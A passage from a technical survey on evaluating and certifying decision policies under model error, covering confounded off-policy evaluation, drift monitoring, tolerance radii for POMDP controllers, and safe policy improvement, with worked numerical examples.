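An operator who has only the alarm cannot count how often a good machine turns faulty. An operator who knows the alarm probabilities can still estimate p from the log, because the alarm stays silent after the first transition with probability 0.9 − 0.7p. Any error in the observed share of silent readings leads to an error 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 times as large in the estimate of p. A radius of 0.05 therefore takes about 1,500 runs if the operator uses only the first reading from each run.

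If the alarm probabilities are also uncertain, very different models can fit the same log. Suppose the operator follows the policy of stopping for good at the first alarm, and the log records when that alarm sounded but not the rewards. Two possible models are:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability per transition | 0.10 | 0.138 |
| Alarm probability if faulty | 0.80 | 0.30 |
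| Alarm probability if good | 0.10 | 0.149 |
| First alarm after the first transition | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| First alarm after the second transition | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| No alarm | 0.676 | 0.676 |
| Value of the policy | 2.305 | 1.327 |

The two models give every possible log the same probability, so even with unlimited data of this kind we could not distinguish them or determine the policy's value. The value is therefore non-identifiable from this log. The operator needs other information, such as inspections of the machine or a separate test of the alarm.

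Hidden states make evaluation harder even when the log contains everything that influenced the logged actions. *Off-policy evaluation in partially observed Markov decision processes under sequential ignorability* (2023) proves that estimating long-run average rewards in this setting is strictly harder than in an MDP. Its estimator still converges to the right value, at a speed that depends on how similar the logged and new policies are and on how quickly the influence of the system's past fades.

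### Hidden confounding

Estimates from logs can also be wrong when the person who chose the actions knew something that the log leaves out. Suppose the operator can see whether the machine is good and also knows the day's workload, which the log doesn't record. On half the days the load is heavy, and a running machine fails with probability 0.16. On the other days it fails with probability 0.04. A policy that always runs a good machine therefore has an average failure probability of 0.10.

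The previous operator knew the load and ran the machine on 25 percent of heavy days and 75 percent of light ones, so three quarters of the logged runs come from light days. The observed failure rate is therefore close to 0.25 × 0.16 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.07. With 10,000 logged runs, the concentration inequality gives a radius of about 0.014, so the interval around 0.07 excludes the true value of 0.10. The load is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that affects both the action and the result.

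*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) replaces the assumption of no confounding with a limit on how strong the confounding can be. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The hidden variable can raise or lower the odds of a logged action by a factor of at most Γ, relative to the odds in the log as a whole. In the example, the machine ran on half of all days, so the overall odds were 1. The odds were 3 on light days and 1/3 on heavy ones, so Γ is 3.

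The planner could correct the log by weighting each run by the action's overall probability divided by its probability on that kind of day, if the log recorded which days were heavy. The weights would be 2 for heavy days and 2/3 for light ones. With Γ = 3, the planner knows only that each next state's average weight lies between 2/3 and 2, and that the corrected probabilities must add up to 1. The failure probability can then be anywhere from about 0.047 to 0.14. This range includes the true value, and more data would not shrink it to a point.

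This gives an uncertainty set for each state and action, so the planner can apply the robust Bellman equation. Bruns-Smith's first version does so without a transition model, by reweighting the values in a standard evaluation method. The second version uses a model and also requires the logged action probabilities to add up to 1 for each value of the hidden variable. This requirement links the actions within a state, so the set is s-rectangular.

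The model-based version can also use expert knowledge through a second parameter, Δ, which limits how far the hidden variable can change the odds of each next state. In the machine example, Δ = 1.5 would lower the upper limit on the failure probability from 0.14 to 0.08. But that limit would be wrong, because heavy loads raise the odds of failure to about 2.5 times the odds in the log. A planner cannot detect this mistake from the log, so Γ and Δ have to come from knowledge of how people chose the actions and how the system works. A planner can also avoid choosing a single value of Γ by raising it until the conclusion changes.

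### Independent and persistent confounders

Bruns-Smith's bounds require the hidden variable to take a new, independent value in every period. The current state then contains everything from the past that matters, so the observed states form an ordinary MDP with uncertain transition probabilities. Bruns-Smith suggests unexpected oil supply shocks as an example from economic policy. But in medicine, hidden variables such as a patient's social circumstances or an undiagnosed chronic illness usually persist from one visit to the next.

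A persistent hidden variable turns the problem into a POMDP. If every machine had a permanently heavy or light load, a machine that had run for a long time without failing would probably have a light one. A good machine would survive ten periods with probability 0.42, the average of 0.84¹⁰ and 0.96¹⁰. If loads were drawn independently each period, the probability would be 0.35. A permanent load would also influence every logged action for that machine, so confounding errors could build up over a whole run.

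Bruns-Smith evaluated the bounds on four small problems with between 3 and 22 states. In each one, the new policy was better than the logged policy if there was no confounding, and Bruns-Smith tested how much confounding would make this uncertain. The model-free bound guaranteed an improvement up to Γ = 6 in a graph problem, but only below Γ = 3 in the other three. The model-based bound guaranteed an improvement in the graph and mountain-car problems at every setting tested, up to 10 for both parameters. In the gridworld, it did so for every Γ if Δ was 2.

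Another test compared the model-based bound with an earlier method by Hongseok Namkoong and co-authors, which also allows persistent confounders. That method can handle confounding in only one period, so both methods assumed that only the first action was confounded:

| | Toy problem | Graph | Mountain car | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New policy, no confounding | 0.52 | 0.70 | −15.7 | −0.36 |
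| Lower bound, independent confounders | 0.25 | 0.40 | −16.0 | −0.41 |
| Lower bound, persistent confounders allowed | 0.04 | 0.03 | −64.5 | −2.39 |
| Logged policy in the main experiment | 0.34 | −0.18 | −18.2 | −0.50 |

In the last two problems, only the bound for independent confounders is above the logged policy's value. The two methods also measure the strength of confounding differently, which could explain part of the gap. When Bruns-Smith gave both the same value of Γ, the earlier method did better in the first two problems, but its bounds for the last two were still too low to be useful. For medical records, the relevant bound is the wider one.

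With γ = 0.95 and horizons from 1 to 200 periods, the lower bounds also fell further below the value without confounding as the horizon grew, especially for Γ = 10. The method treats the frequencies in the log as exact, so the planner still has to add an allowance for sampling error.

### Estimating a single value

Other methods use a confounded log to estimate the policy's value rather than bound it. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (Tennenholtz, Shalit and Mannor, 2019) treats the hidden state of a POMDP as the confounder. Past and future are independent given the hidden state, so observations from before and after an action can together stand in for that state.

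Later methods, such as the one in *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* (Shi, Uehara and colleagues, 2021), use bridge functions. A bridge function assigns a number to each observation so that, in every hidden state, the average of these numbers equals the quantity of interest. If that quantity is the reward for running the machine, it is 1 when the machine is good and −4 when it is faulty. Assigning 1.71 to silence and −5.43 to an alarm gives an average of 0.9 × 1.71 − 0.1 × 5.43 ≈ 1 for a good machine and 0.2 × 1.71 − 0.8 × 5.43 ≈ −4 for a faulty one. The actual methods have to find such a function from the log without knowing the alarm probabilities.

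No bridge function exists if the alarm is equally likely in both states. If the alarm sounds with probability 0.50 for a faulty machine and 0.45 for a good one, the function exists but must take the values 46 and −54, so small errors in the observed frequencies have large effects. Rank conditions rule out the equal-probability case by requiring that the observations carry enough information to distinguish the hidden states.

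*Breaking the Order Barrier* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how quickly the error of such estimates shrinks. Under certain rank conditions, the error is of order T^1.5/√n for n runs with a horizon of T, and an additional condition improves this to T/√n. The error can grow much faster if the policy uses its full history, because it then includes a factor of (|O||A|)^(T/2), where |O| and |A| are the numbers of observations and actions. For two observations, two actions and a horizon of 10, this factor is 1,024, compared with 2 for a policy that uses only the latest observation.

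If their assumptions hold, these methods converge to the policy's true value, whereas Bruns-Smith's interval keeps a positive width. If the assumptions fail, the methods can converge to a wrong value, and the statistical error still shrinks, so a small error doesn't show that the estimate is right. Uehara and colleagues point out in *Future-Dependent Value-Based Off-Policy Evaluation in POMDPs* that bridge-function methods require the logged actions to depend only on the hidden state. An operator who reacted to the alarm itself would violate this condition, and such situations are common.

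### Change after the data were collected

Even a perfect log covers only the past. A machine that failed with probability 0.10 last year may fail more often now, and no amount of last year's data can rule this out, so the planner has to assume something about how fast the system can change.

Suppose the failure probability can change by at most 0.0001 per day and the log gains one transition from the good state each day. The average over the last n days can differ from today's probability by about 0.0001 × n/2, in addition to the sampling error. A longer record reduces the sampling error but includes more outdated days. The combined radius is smallest at about 570 days, where it is 0.085 at 95 percent confidence. If the policy is to run for another 100 days, the planner has to add 0.01 to the radius for future change. A sudden breakdown would violate the assumed limit on daily change.

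Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, analyse a simulator that was exact when its developers calibrated it. A hidden variable, such as customer demand, then changes. They assume a limit on how much it changes per period, which they say a sudden shock could exceed.

### Monitoring the bound

An operator who can see the state can check whether the failure probability is still at most 0.15. One way is to keep a score that starts at 1 and compares a failure probability of 0.25 with one of 0.15. Each failure multiplies the score by 0.25/0.15, or about 1.67, and each period in which a good machine stays good multiplies it by 0.75/0.85, or about 0.88. If the true probability never exceeds 0.15, the score has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, by Ville's inequality. The operator can therefore check the score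 after every transition and stop trusting the bound if it reaches 20. If the failure probability is 0.25 from the start, the score takes about 90 transitions on average to reach 20.

A long period without problems pushes the score close to zero, so a later change would take much longer to detect. The cumulative sum test, which goes back to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page, avoids this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The test will eventually raise a false alarm, but with a threshold of 1,000 this takes at least 1,000 transitions on average. With the same threshold, detecting a rise to 0.25 takes about 200 transitions.

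The bound may not hold even when a monitor detects no violation. A test designed to detect a failure probability of 0.25 may take extremely long to detect one of 0.16, which also violates the bound. Hidden states can also make a change invisible. If the machine changed from model A to model B in the earlier table, the alarms would follow the same pattern, but the policy's value would fall from 2.305 to 1.327.

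Monitoring also misses changes in the results of actions that nobody takes. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a shop that sells out every day. Its records show that customers bought everything in stock, but not whether they would have bought more. A change in this unmet demand doesn't affect the value of the current policy, but it can invalidate the interval for a new policy that orders more stock.

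The results of familiar actions sometimes reveal such a change. Suppose demand is a mixture of a few known types, and the operator knows how each type responds to every order size. Parikh and colleagues prove that the results of actions already in use determine the mixture if the types respond differently enough to those actions, which is again a rank condition. Otherwise, someone has to try the other actions.

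Suppose each trial of an untested action costs at least c if the system has not changed. Parikh and colleagues show that a test with a false alarm rate of α and a probability ϑ of missing a real change has an expected cost of at least c(1 − α − ϑ) in an unchanged system. The proof works because the changed and unchanged systems produce identical data until someone tries an affected action. With c = 2, a 5 percent false alarm rate and a 10 percent chance of missing the change, the expected cost is at least 1.7.

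They also simulated a fleet of vending machines to see when such trials are worthwhile. When unsold stock cost little, no strategy earned more than a few percent above the simulator's original policy. When unsold stock was expensive and demand changed at many machines, strategies that ran limited experiments earned the most in most scenarios. When demand changed at only a few machines and the change was hidden, updating the simulator from ordinary sales data was better.

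## How much model error can a given policy tolerate?

A planner may have no reliable limit on the model's error. Nobody may know, for example, how far a camera's calibration will drift during a mission. The planner can still choose the lowest acceptable value and calculate how wrong the model would have to be before the policy could fall below it. The policy's tolerance is the largest radius at which its robust value still meets the requirement:

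ρ* = max { ρ : robust value of π at radius ρ ≥ required value }

Control theorists use a similar quantity, the stability radius, which dates from the early 1960s.

Suppose the policy of stopping for good at the first alarm must have a value of at least 2.0. Its value falls as the failure probability p rises, so the worst model at radius ρ has p = 0.10 + ρ. Solving 2.71 − 4.20p + 1.53p² = 2.0 gives p ≈ 0.181, so the policy can tolerate an error of about 0.081 in p.

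The policy that sometimes restarts the machine earns slightly more in the reference model, 2.307 instead of 2.305. But its value drops to 2.0 at p ≈ 0.166, so its tolerance is only 0.066. A planner who is unsure about p may prefer the policy with the slightly lower reference value. In *Robust Satisficing MDPs*, Ruan, Zhou and colleagues (2023) study the related design problem, where the user sets a target return and the method searches for a policy that achieves it despite model error. The target is a soft constraint, and in their experiments it could be much higher than the best worst-case return of an ordinary robust MDP.

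### Finding the largest safe radius

Every model allowed at a smaller radius is also allowed at a larger one. The robust value is the policy's lowest value over the allowed models, so it can only fall or stay the same as the radius grows. If a policy fails the requirement at one radius, it also fails at every larger one.

The planner can therefore use bisection, which repeatedly tests the midpoint of the remaining range. In the machine example, the policy passes at radius 0 and fails at radius 1, where nature can make the machine fail with certainty. The next tests are:

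| Radius | Highest failure probability | Robust value | Meets 2.0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.741 | no |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.427 | no |
| 0.125 | 0.225 | 1.842 | no |
| 0.0625 | 0.1625 | 2.068 | yes |
| 0.0938 | 0.1938 | 1.954 | no |
| 0.0781 | 0.1781 | 2.010 | yes |

The tolerance now lies between 0.078 and 0.094. After 24 tests, the range is narrower than 10⁻⁷. The planner should report its lower end, because the policy passed there.

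A planner who can't compute the robust value can use any valid lower bound on it. The resulting tolerance is safe but may be smaller than the true one. For the machine, the simulation lemma limits the loss to 5(3ρ − ρ²), which guarantees a tolerance of only 0.020. The bound that uses the spread of next-state values limits the loss to 4.217ρ and guarantees 0.072.

### Errors in the observation model

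Kraske and colleagues solve the tolerance problem for errors in the observation probabilities, assuming that the transition model is exact. One of their motivating examples is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system whose policy is based on an approximate observation model. Engineers have to check such a policy against the range of sensors it may be used with.

The radius δ limits the change in each observation probability separately. Observations that are impossible in the reference model stay impossible, and the probabilities of the others can't fall below a small lower bound, which can be set to zero. The user specifies the largest acceptable loss compared with the reference value.

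When the machine's p is fixed at 0.10, the worst alarm error raises the probabilities of both false alarms and missed faults. The policy's value falls to 2.0 when each probability has risen by about 0.099, to roughly 0.20 for false alarms and 0.30 for missed faults.

Kraske and colleagues consider both fixed and history-dependent errors, which correspond to the sticky and non-sticky nature of Bovy and colleagues.

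They illustrate the difference with a rover that can drive through a sandy corridor or take a longer route around it. The sand is passable if it is large and smooth or small and angular, and all four combinations of size and texture are equally likely. Driving through earns 1 if the sand is passable and 0 if the rover gets stuck, while going around always earns 0.9. The rover measures the size and then the texture, and each reading is correct with probability 0.99. It picks the right route if both readings are correct, and also if both are wrong, because the two errors cancel out.

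With δ = 0.1, a fixed error can make each reading wrong with probability 0.11. The rover then chooses correctly with probability 0.89² + 0.11² = 0.804, and the policy's value is 0.852. A history-dependent error can lower the value further. If the size reading was wrong, nature makes the texture reading correct with probability 0.99, so two wrong readings rarely cancel. The probability of a correct choice falls to 0.89² + 0.11 × 0.01 = 0.793, and the value to 0.847. If the operator accepts a 10 percent loss, the policy can tolerate a fixed error of up to 0.1078 or a history-dependent error of up to 0.1006.

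Extra freedom for nature can never raise the tolerance, so the figure for history-dependent errors is also safe for fixed ones.

### Why memory nodes are enough

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon, so a planner can't search for a separate error after each one. Kraske and colleagues prove that it doesn't need to if the policy is a finite-state controller, because errors that depend only on the controller's memory node can do as much harm as those that depend on the full history.

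The proof works backwards from the last period. Suppose two histories lead to the same memory node and hidden state, with the same number of periods left. The controller will react to future observations in the same way after both, and nature can choose from the same errors. The worst possible future is therefore the same, so nature gains nothing by distinguishing the histories. The worst error at a node can still change from period to period when the horizon is finite, but with discounting and an infinite horizon, nature can use one error per node throughout.

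### The two-step interval chain

The planner has to find the worst node-dependent error. If it searches using an interval version of the product chain, which tracks the hidden state and memory node together, the search can include impossible models. Each probability in this chain is a transition probability times an observation probability, and the interval method checks only that these products add up to 1.

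Suppose the machine's failure probability is exactly 0.10 and the alarm probabilities can be off by 0.05. After the first transition, the four possible results have these intervals:

| Result | Reference probability | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Good, silent | 0.81 | 0.765 to 0.855 |
| Good, alarm | 0.09 | 0.045 to 0.135 |
| Faulty, silent | 0.02 | 0.015 to 0.025 |
| Faulty, alarm | 0.08 | 0.075 to 0.085 |

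Nature could choose the probabilities 0.765, 0.125, 0.025 and 0.085, which add up to 1 but make the machine faulty with probability 0.11 instead of the known 0.10.

Kraske and colleagues avoid this by splitting each period into two steps. The hidden state changes first, with exact transition probabilities. The observation then moves the controller to its next node, with probabilities that lie within intervals. The probabilities in each step must sum to 1 separately. The chain takes twice as many steps as the original process, so each step uses a discount factor of √γ, and only every other step earns a reward. The planner can then find the worst case with the sorting method for interval models.

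The paper's second step is too narrow when several observations lead to the same node, because it lets their combined probability change by only δ. Suppose there are four observations with probability 0.25 each, and two of them lead to node A. With δ = 0.1, both probabilities can rise to 0.35, so the probability of reaching A can rise by 0.2. A planner can fix this by giving each observation its own interval. The problem doesn't affect the paper's experiments, where each measurement has only two possible results.

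### Running time and tests

For history-dependent errors, the planner can write each test as a linear program. The total running time is polynomial in the size of the chain, and also in the number of periods if the horizon is finite and there is no discounting.

Fixed errors are harder because the same unknown probability can appear at many memory nodes. Checking whether a radius is safe is NP-hard, and the known upper limit on the running time is exponential in the number of unknown probabilities. Kraske and colleagues use an existing method called parameter lifting. It first lets each occurrence of the same probability take a different value, which gives a conservative bound, and then divides the range of possible errors into smaller regions until the bound is tight enough.

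They checked the history-dependent method on three standard problems. In Tiger, the agent listens at two doors to find out which one hides a tiger. In RockSample, a rover uses a noisy sensor to decide which rocks are worth collecting. In Baby, a carer decides when to feed a baby based on its crying. The tolerances for three levels of acceptable loss were:

| | 5 percent loss | 25 percent loss | 85 percent loss |
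|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.0031 | 0.0149 | 0.0469 |
| RockSample, 5 by 5 grid | 0.1413 | 0.7063 | 1 |
| Baby | 0.0268 | 0.1405 | 0.4980 |

In RockSample, a tolerance of 1 means that no sensor error can cause a loss of 85 percent, because the worst possible loss is about 35 percent.

For each radius, they also drew at least 100,000 random error models with probabilities at the limits of their ranges. The worst losses were within 0.3 percentage points of the calculated losses and never exceeded them. The worst random fixed errors were about as harmful as history-dependent ones, so allowing history dependence hardly reduced the tolerance in these problems.

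The running times for a 10 percent loss show how differently the two versions scale:

| Problem | Hidden states | States in the two-step chain | Time, history-dependent | Time, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample, 5 by 5 | 801 | 33,643 | 1.7 s | 121 s |
| RockSample, 7 by 7 | 6,273 | 376,381 | 351 s | 12,487 s |
| RockSample, 8 by 8 | 16,385 | 1,540,191 | 1,844 s | not reported |
| Tiger, 5 steps | 12 | 385 | 0.006 s | 277 s |
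| Tiger, 6 steps | 14 | 729 | 0.013 s | out of memory |

The paper says the method scales to tens of thousands of states, although the largest POMDP has 16,385. For fixed errors, the number of unknown probabilities that affect the result matters more than the number of states. The 7 by 7 RockSample had only two such probabilities after simplification, while the small Tiger problem that ran out of memory had ten.

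The theorems assume exact values, but the programs compute them to a precision of 10⁻⁷. The loss at the reported radius can therefore exceed the limit by a similar amount.

### Case studies

In a larger version of the rover problem, the rover must navigate a grid to reach its target. An acceptable loss of 20 percent gave a tolerance of 0.2. Kraske and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with the reference model and with the worst model within this tolerance. When the sand was passable, the rover took the longer route more often under the worst model, but it still arrived. Most of the loss came from cases where wrong readings sent the rover into impassable sand.

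In the second study, a doctor uses a test to decide when to treat cancer. The test misses 20 percent of early cancers and gives a false positive for 5 percent of healthy patients. The treatment policy is worth 98.53 quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length and quality of life. The tolerable model error rises with the acceptable loss in value and reaches 1 at a loss of about 48 years. Even the most misleading test can't reduce the policy's value by more than this, partly because the policy waits at least four periods before each test and few patients develop cancer in that time.

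The third study compares two policies for inspecting parts, half of which are faulty. One relies on a measurement that is 99 percent accurate, and the other on a measurement that is only about 90 percent accurate. Each policy accepts roughly 1 in 100 faulty parts in its own reference model, but the second tolerates much more measurement error.

Repeated measurements can make a policy more tolerant of model error. Suppose an inspector accepts a part only after it passes twice in a row. If each measurement is 90.2 percent accurate, a faulty part passes both times with probability 0.098² ≈ 0.01. If the accuracy falls by 5 percentage points, this probability rises to about 0.022. For an inspector who relies on one 99 percent accurate measurement, the same fall raises the probability of accepting a faulty part from 0.01 to 0.06.

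The model in this study penalises only accepted faulty parts, so a policy that rejected every part would have a perfect score and a tolerance of 1. A high tolerance is useful only if the value includes everything the operator cares about.

### Errors in the transition model

The monotonicity argument and bisection also work for transition errors, because they only require the uncertainty set to grow with the radius. The memory-node argument should also hold if nature can choose the probabilities separately for each state and action, because two histories with the same hidden state, node and remaining time still have the same worst future. Kraske and colleagues prove this only for observation errors, but Galesloot and colleagues already use node-dependent transition errors to compute a controller's guaranteed cost.

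In the two-step chain, the intervals would move from the observation step to the transition step. For total variation sets, the planner can use the usual sorting procedure at the transition step. If the radius limits each transition probability separately, fixing the controller gives a robust Markov chain like those studied in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (2026). Each bisection test then takes polynomial time for a fixed discount factor.

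The paper's complexity results for fixed errors don't directly cover transitions. A fixed transition probability can also appear at many memory nodes, which links the chain's probabilities in the same way. The tolerance for node-dependent errors is still a safe substitute, as it is for observations.

The rule that impossible events stay impossible may be harder to justify for transitions than for observations. A sensor with two readings can't produce a third, but a robot may end up somewhere its designers never considered. The controller also needs a rule for any new observation it might receive there.

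Separate tolerances for transitions and observations don't hold at the same time. The machine policy tolerates an error of 0.081 in the failure probability if the alarm model is exact, and 0.099 in the alarm probabilities if the failure probability is exact. If all these probabilities can be off by the same amount, the tolerance is about 0.043.

### What a single number leaves out

A single radius treats all errors of the same size alike, although some matter much more than others. Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, calculate how strongly a policy's value depends on each uncertain probability. In their example, a vehicle delivers a package across five types of terrain and may slip and fail to move at each step. With the estimated slip probabilities, the trip takes 25.51 steps on average. If one extra step is acceptable,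 their figures imply these tolerances:

| Terrain | Change in steps per unit of slip probability | Tolerance if only this estimate is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.00 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 2.93 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0 | any error |
| 4 | 22.96 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 8.59 | 0.097 |

The vehicle never crosses terrain 3, so the slip probability there doesn't matter. If all five estimates can be wrong by the same amount, the tolerance is only 0.019. An engineer who saw only this number might spend as much effort measuring terrain 3 as terrain 4.

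The most sensitive probability isn't always the best one to measure next. Badings and colleagues had 60 samples from terrain 4 but only 12 from terrain 1. One more sample from terrain 1 would lower their upper bound on travel time by about 2.74 steps, compared with 0.07 for terrain 4. Their method can find the most influential probabilities without calculating every sensitivity, and it worked on models with over a million states. Kraske and colleagues note, as a limitation, that their own method doesn't provide such information.

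A planner could also give each state its own tolerance. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) gives margins that depend on the state and the control input, for controllers that must, for example, reach a target or stay in a safe area. These margins are larger than earlier bounds. The method covers disturbances to systems without random transitions, and extending it to systems with random transitions is future work.

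The tolerance also depends on how the planner measures error. With ten equally likely outcomes, changes of up to 0.05 in each probability can add up to a total variation distance of 0.25. A tolerance of 0.05 per probability therefore corresponds to a total variation tolerance of 0.05 to 0.25, depending on the policy.

Other tolerances don't concern probabilities at all. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) certifies how far an attacker can shift the states that a learned policy observes before its expected return may fall below a target. The policy adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its observations. If its return is at least r with probability q or more, and returns are never negative, then it keeps an expected return of ξ for shifts up to

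σ [ Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(ξ/r) ]

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.2, q = 0.99 and a target of half of r, the radius is about 0.47. This limits the combined size of the shifts over the whole run, so an attacker who spreads them evenly over 100 steps can shift each observation by only 0.047. The number can't be compared with a tolerance of 0.47 in a probability.

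A percentage loss can be misleading too. If the operator received an extra reward of 10 per period whatever happened, the machine policy's value would rise from 2.305 to 32.305. A 10 percent loss would then be 3.23 instead of 0.23, and the policy would appear far more tolerant although nothing about the machine had changed. An absolute requirement avoids this, but the tolerance can still depend heavily on the required value. The machine policy's tolerance is 0.027 for a required value of 2.2, 0.081 for 2.0 and 0.137 for 1.8.

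An error larger than the tolerance doesn't always make the policy fail, because the tolerance is calculated for errors in the most harmful direction. If the failure probability is 0.10 in the reference model but 0.01 in reality, the model is off by 0.09, yet the policy earns more than expected.

The tolerance also doesn't measure how likely a harmful error is. A tolerance of 0.081 is enough if the failure probability is known to within 0.02, but too small if the estimate could be off by 0.15. The planner still needs evidence about the actual error, and the tolerance determines how much is enough. With the concentration inequality for two possible next states, 282 observed transitions from the good state give a radius of 0.081 at 95 percent confidence. If the observed failure rate is 0.10, those transitions are enough to establish a value of at least 2.0, so the operator doesn't need to collect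 the 738 required for a radius of 0.05.

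## When does a value interval justify deploying a policy?

A value interval can settle a decision only after someone has set the lowest acceptable value. The planner can then follow three rules:

- If the lower bound meets the required value, deploy the policy.
- If the upper bound is below the required value, reject the policy.
- If the required value lies between the bounds, collect more data, compute tighter bounds, restrict the policy's use or keep the current policy.

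The first two rules are only as reliable as the discrepancy bound used to compute the interval. The second rule also needs the optimistic upper bound, because an upper bound on the robust value limits the policy's value only under the worst model.

For the policy of stopping for good at the first alarm, the rules give different answers depending on the method and the requirement:

| Method | Value interval | Required 2.0 | Required 2.2 | Required 2.6 |
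|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation lemma | 1.57 to 3.04 | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Spread of next-state values | 2.09 to 2.52 | deploy | undecided | reject |
| Exact calculation | 2.114 to 2.504 | deploy | undecided | reject |

If the required value is 2.0, the simulation lemma's bound is too loose to show whether the policy meets it. The policy's value is at least 2.114 in every model in the uncertainty set, so a tighter bound is enough to justify deploying it without new data.

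If the required value is 2.2, a better calculation can't justify deployment, because the set includes a failure probability of 0.15, at which the policy is worth only 2.114. A planner can often detect this by searching the set for a model in which the policy's value is below the requirement. If there is one, the planner has to shrink the set or change the plan. About 2,500 observed transitions from the good state would be enough to approve the policy at 2.2, provided that a tenth of them are failures. The operator could also restrict the policy to machines with a failure probability below 0.127, where it is worth at least 2.2.

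### Comparing a new policy with the current one

A new policy is often required to do at least as well as the current one. Comparing the two policies' value intervals can then be misleading. Suppose there are two possible models, and the new policy is worth 5 in the first and 9 in the second, while the current policy is worth 4 and 8. The intervals overlap from 5 to 8, yet the new policy is better by 1 in both models. They overlap because the new policy's value in the first model is lower than the current policy's value in the second, but only one of these models can be true. The planner should therefore bound the difference between the two values within each model.

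Suppose the machine's operator currently ignores the alarm and never stops the machine. This policy is worth 3 − 15p + 5p², or between 0.863 and 2.263 for failure probabilities from 0.05 to 0.15. Stopping for good at the first alarm is worth between 2.114 and 2.504, so the intervals overlap. For any single p, the gain from switching to the new policy is

−0.29 + 10.80p − 3.47p²

which runs from 0.241 to 1.252 over the uncertainty set. The operator should switch.

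The operator might then consider the policy that restarts the machine when silence follows an alarm. Its value minus that of stopping for good is 0.09 − 0.90p + 0.17p², which runs from −0.041 to 0.045. Subtracting the two policies' separate intervals would give a range ten times as wide, from −0.431 to 0.435. The direct bound is narrower because the policies act differently only in the last period, after an alarm and then silence, so the rest of their values cancels. Restarting is better only if p is below about 0.102, so without better data the operator has no guarantee that changing policies again would be an improvement.

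### Robust baseline regret

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, build this comparison into the search for a new policy. Their method looks for the policy π with the largest guaranteed improvement over the current policy π_B, which they call the baseline:

max over π of min over P of [ V(π, P) − V(π_B, P) ]

A policy's guaranteed improvement is its smallest gain in value over the baseline across all models P in the uncertainty set, with both policies evaluated under the same P. The baseline has zero improvement over itself, so the best guaranteed improvement can't be negative. If the uncertainty set contains the true model, the policy that maximizes guaranteed improvement is at least as good as the baseline.

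The usual test requires the new policy's lowest value to be at least as high as the baseline's highest value. A baseline whose value varies across models fails this test even against itself. Petrik and colleagues give an example in which both policies pass through the same uncertain part of the system. In one model, the new policy earns 11 and the baseline earns 10. In the other, the new policy earns −9 and the baseline earns −10. The new policy is better by 1 in both models, but the test rejects it because −9 is less than 10.

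In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always among the best. With this objective, a planner may have to choose actions at random. In another example of theirs, the new policy can take one of two actions:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 |
| Action 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Action 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each action half the time | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Action 1 improves on the baseline only in model 1, and action 2 only in model 2, so neither guarantees any improvement. Choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an average improvement of 0.5.

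Finding the best policy for this objective is NP-hard, even for rectangular uncertainty sets. So is the smaller task of finding the worst model for a given pair of policies. For a single policy, we can choose the worst transition probabilities for each state and action separately. But probabilities that harm the new policy may harm the baseline even more, and the balance depends on how often each policy visits that state, which depends on the probabilities chosen elsewhere. The proof shows that a fast method for this task could also solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

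The problem becomes easy if the planner knows the transition probabilities for all the baseline's actions. The baseline's value is then the same in every model, so maximising the guaranteed improvement is the same as maximising the robust value. The approximate algorithm of Petrik and colleagues treats these probabilities as known even when they aren't. They argue that the baseline's transitions have the most data, because logs usually come from the baseline, and that errors in these transitions often affect both policies in similar ways.

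The guarantee no longer holds with this shortcut. Suppose the baseline's action is worth 5 in the reference model but could be worth anything from 3 to 7, and another action is certainly worth 5.5. Switching is an improvement of 0.5 under the approximation, but it could actually reduce the value by 1.5.

Petrik and colleagues tested the approximation in two simulations. The first modelled customers on a website, with a baseline that ignored part of the customer's state. In the second, a battery owner bought and sold electricity, and the baseline used a simplified version of the price process. With few samples in the website problem, the approximation improved on the baseline much more than the usual robust method did. A planner who simply trusted the reference model could do far worse than the baseline. The website data came from a policy that chose actions at random, not from the baseline,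 so the argument about well-measured baseline transitions didn't apply. In the battery problem, the approximation did best in most cases, though the results average only five runs.

### Keeping the current policy where data are scarce

Safe policy improvement methods use a log to find a policy that, with high probability, is no worse than the current one, or worse by at most a stated amount. In 2019, Laroche and co-authors introduced a widely used version, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which changes the policy only where the log has enough data.

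Suppose the current policy takes three actions in some state with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the log contains 200, 150 and 4 examples of them. With a threshold of 50, the third action has too little data, so it keeps its probability of 0.2. The remaining 0.8 goes to whichever of the first two actions looks better in the model estimated from the log.

The method guarantees, with probability 1 − δ, that the new policy loses at most ζ compared with the current one. For a threshold of N examples, one version of the limit is

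ζ = 4V_max/(1 − γ) · √( (2/N) ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ) ) − estimated gain

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, V_max is an upper bound on the absolute value of any policy, and the estimated gain is the new policy's advantage in the model estimated from the log.

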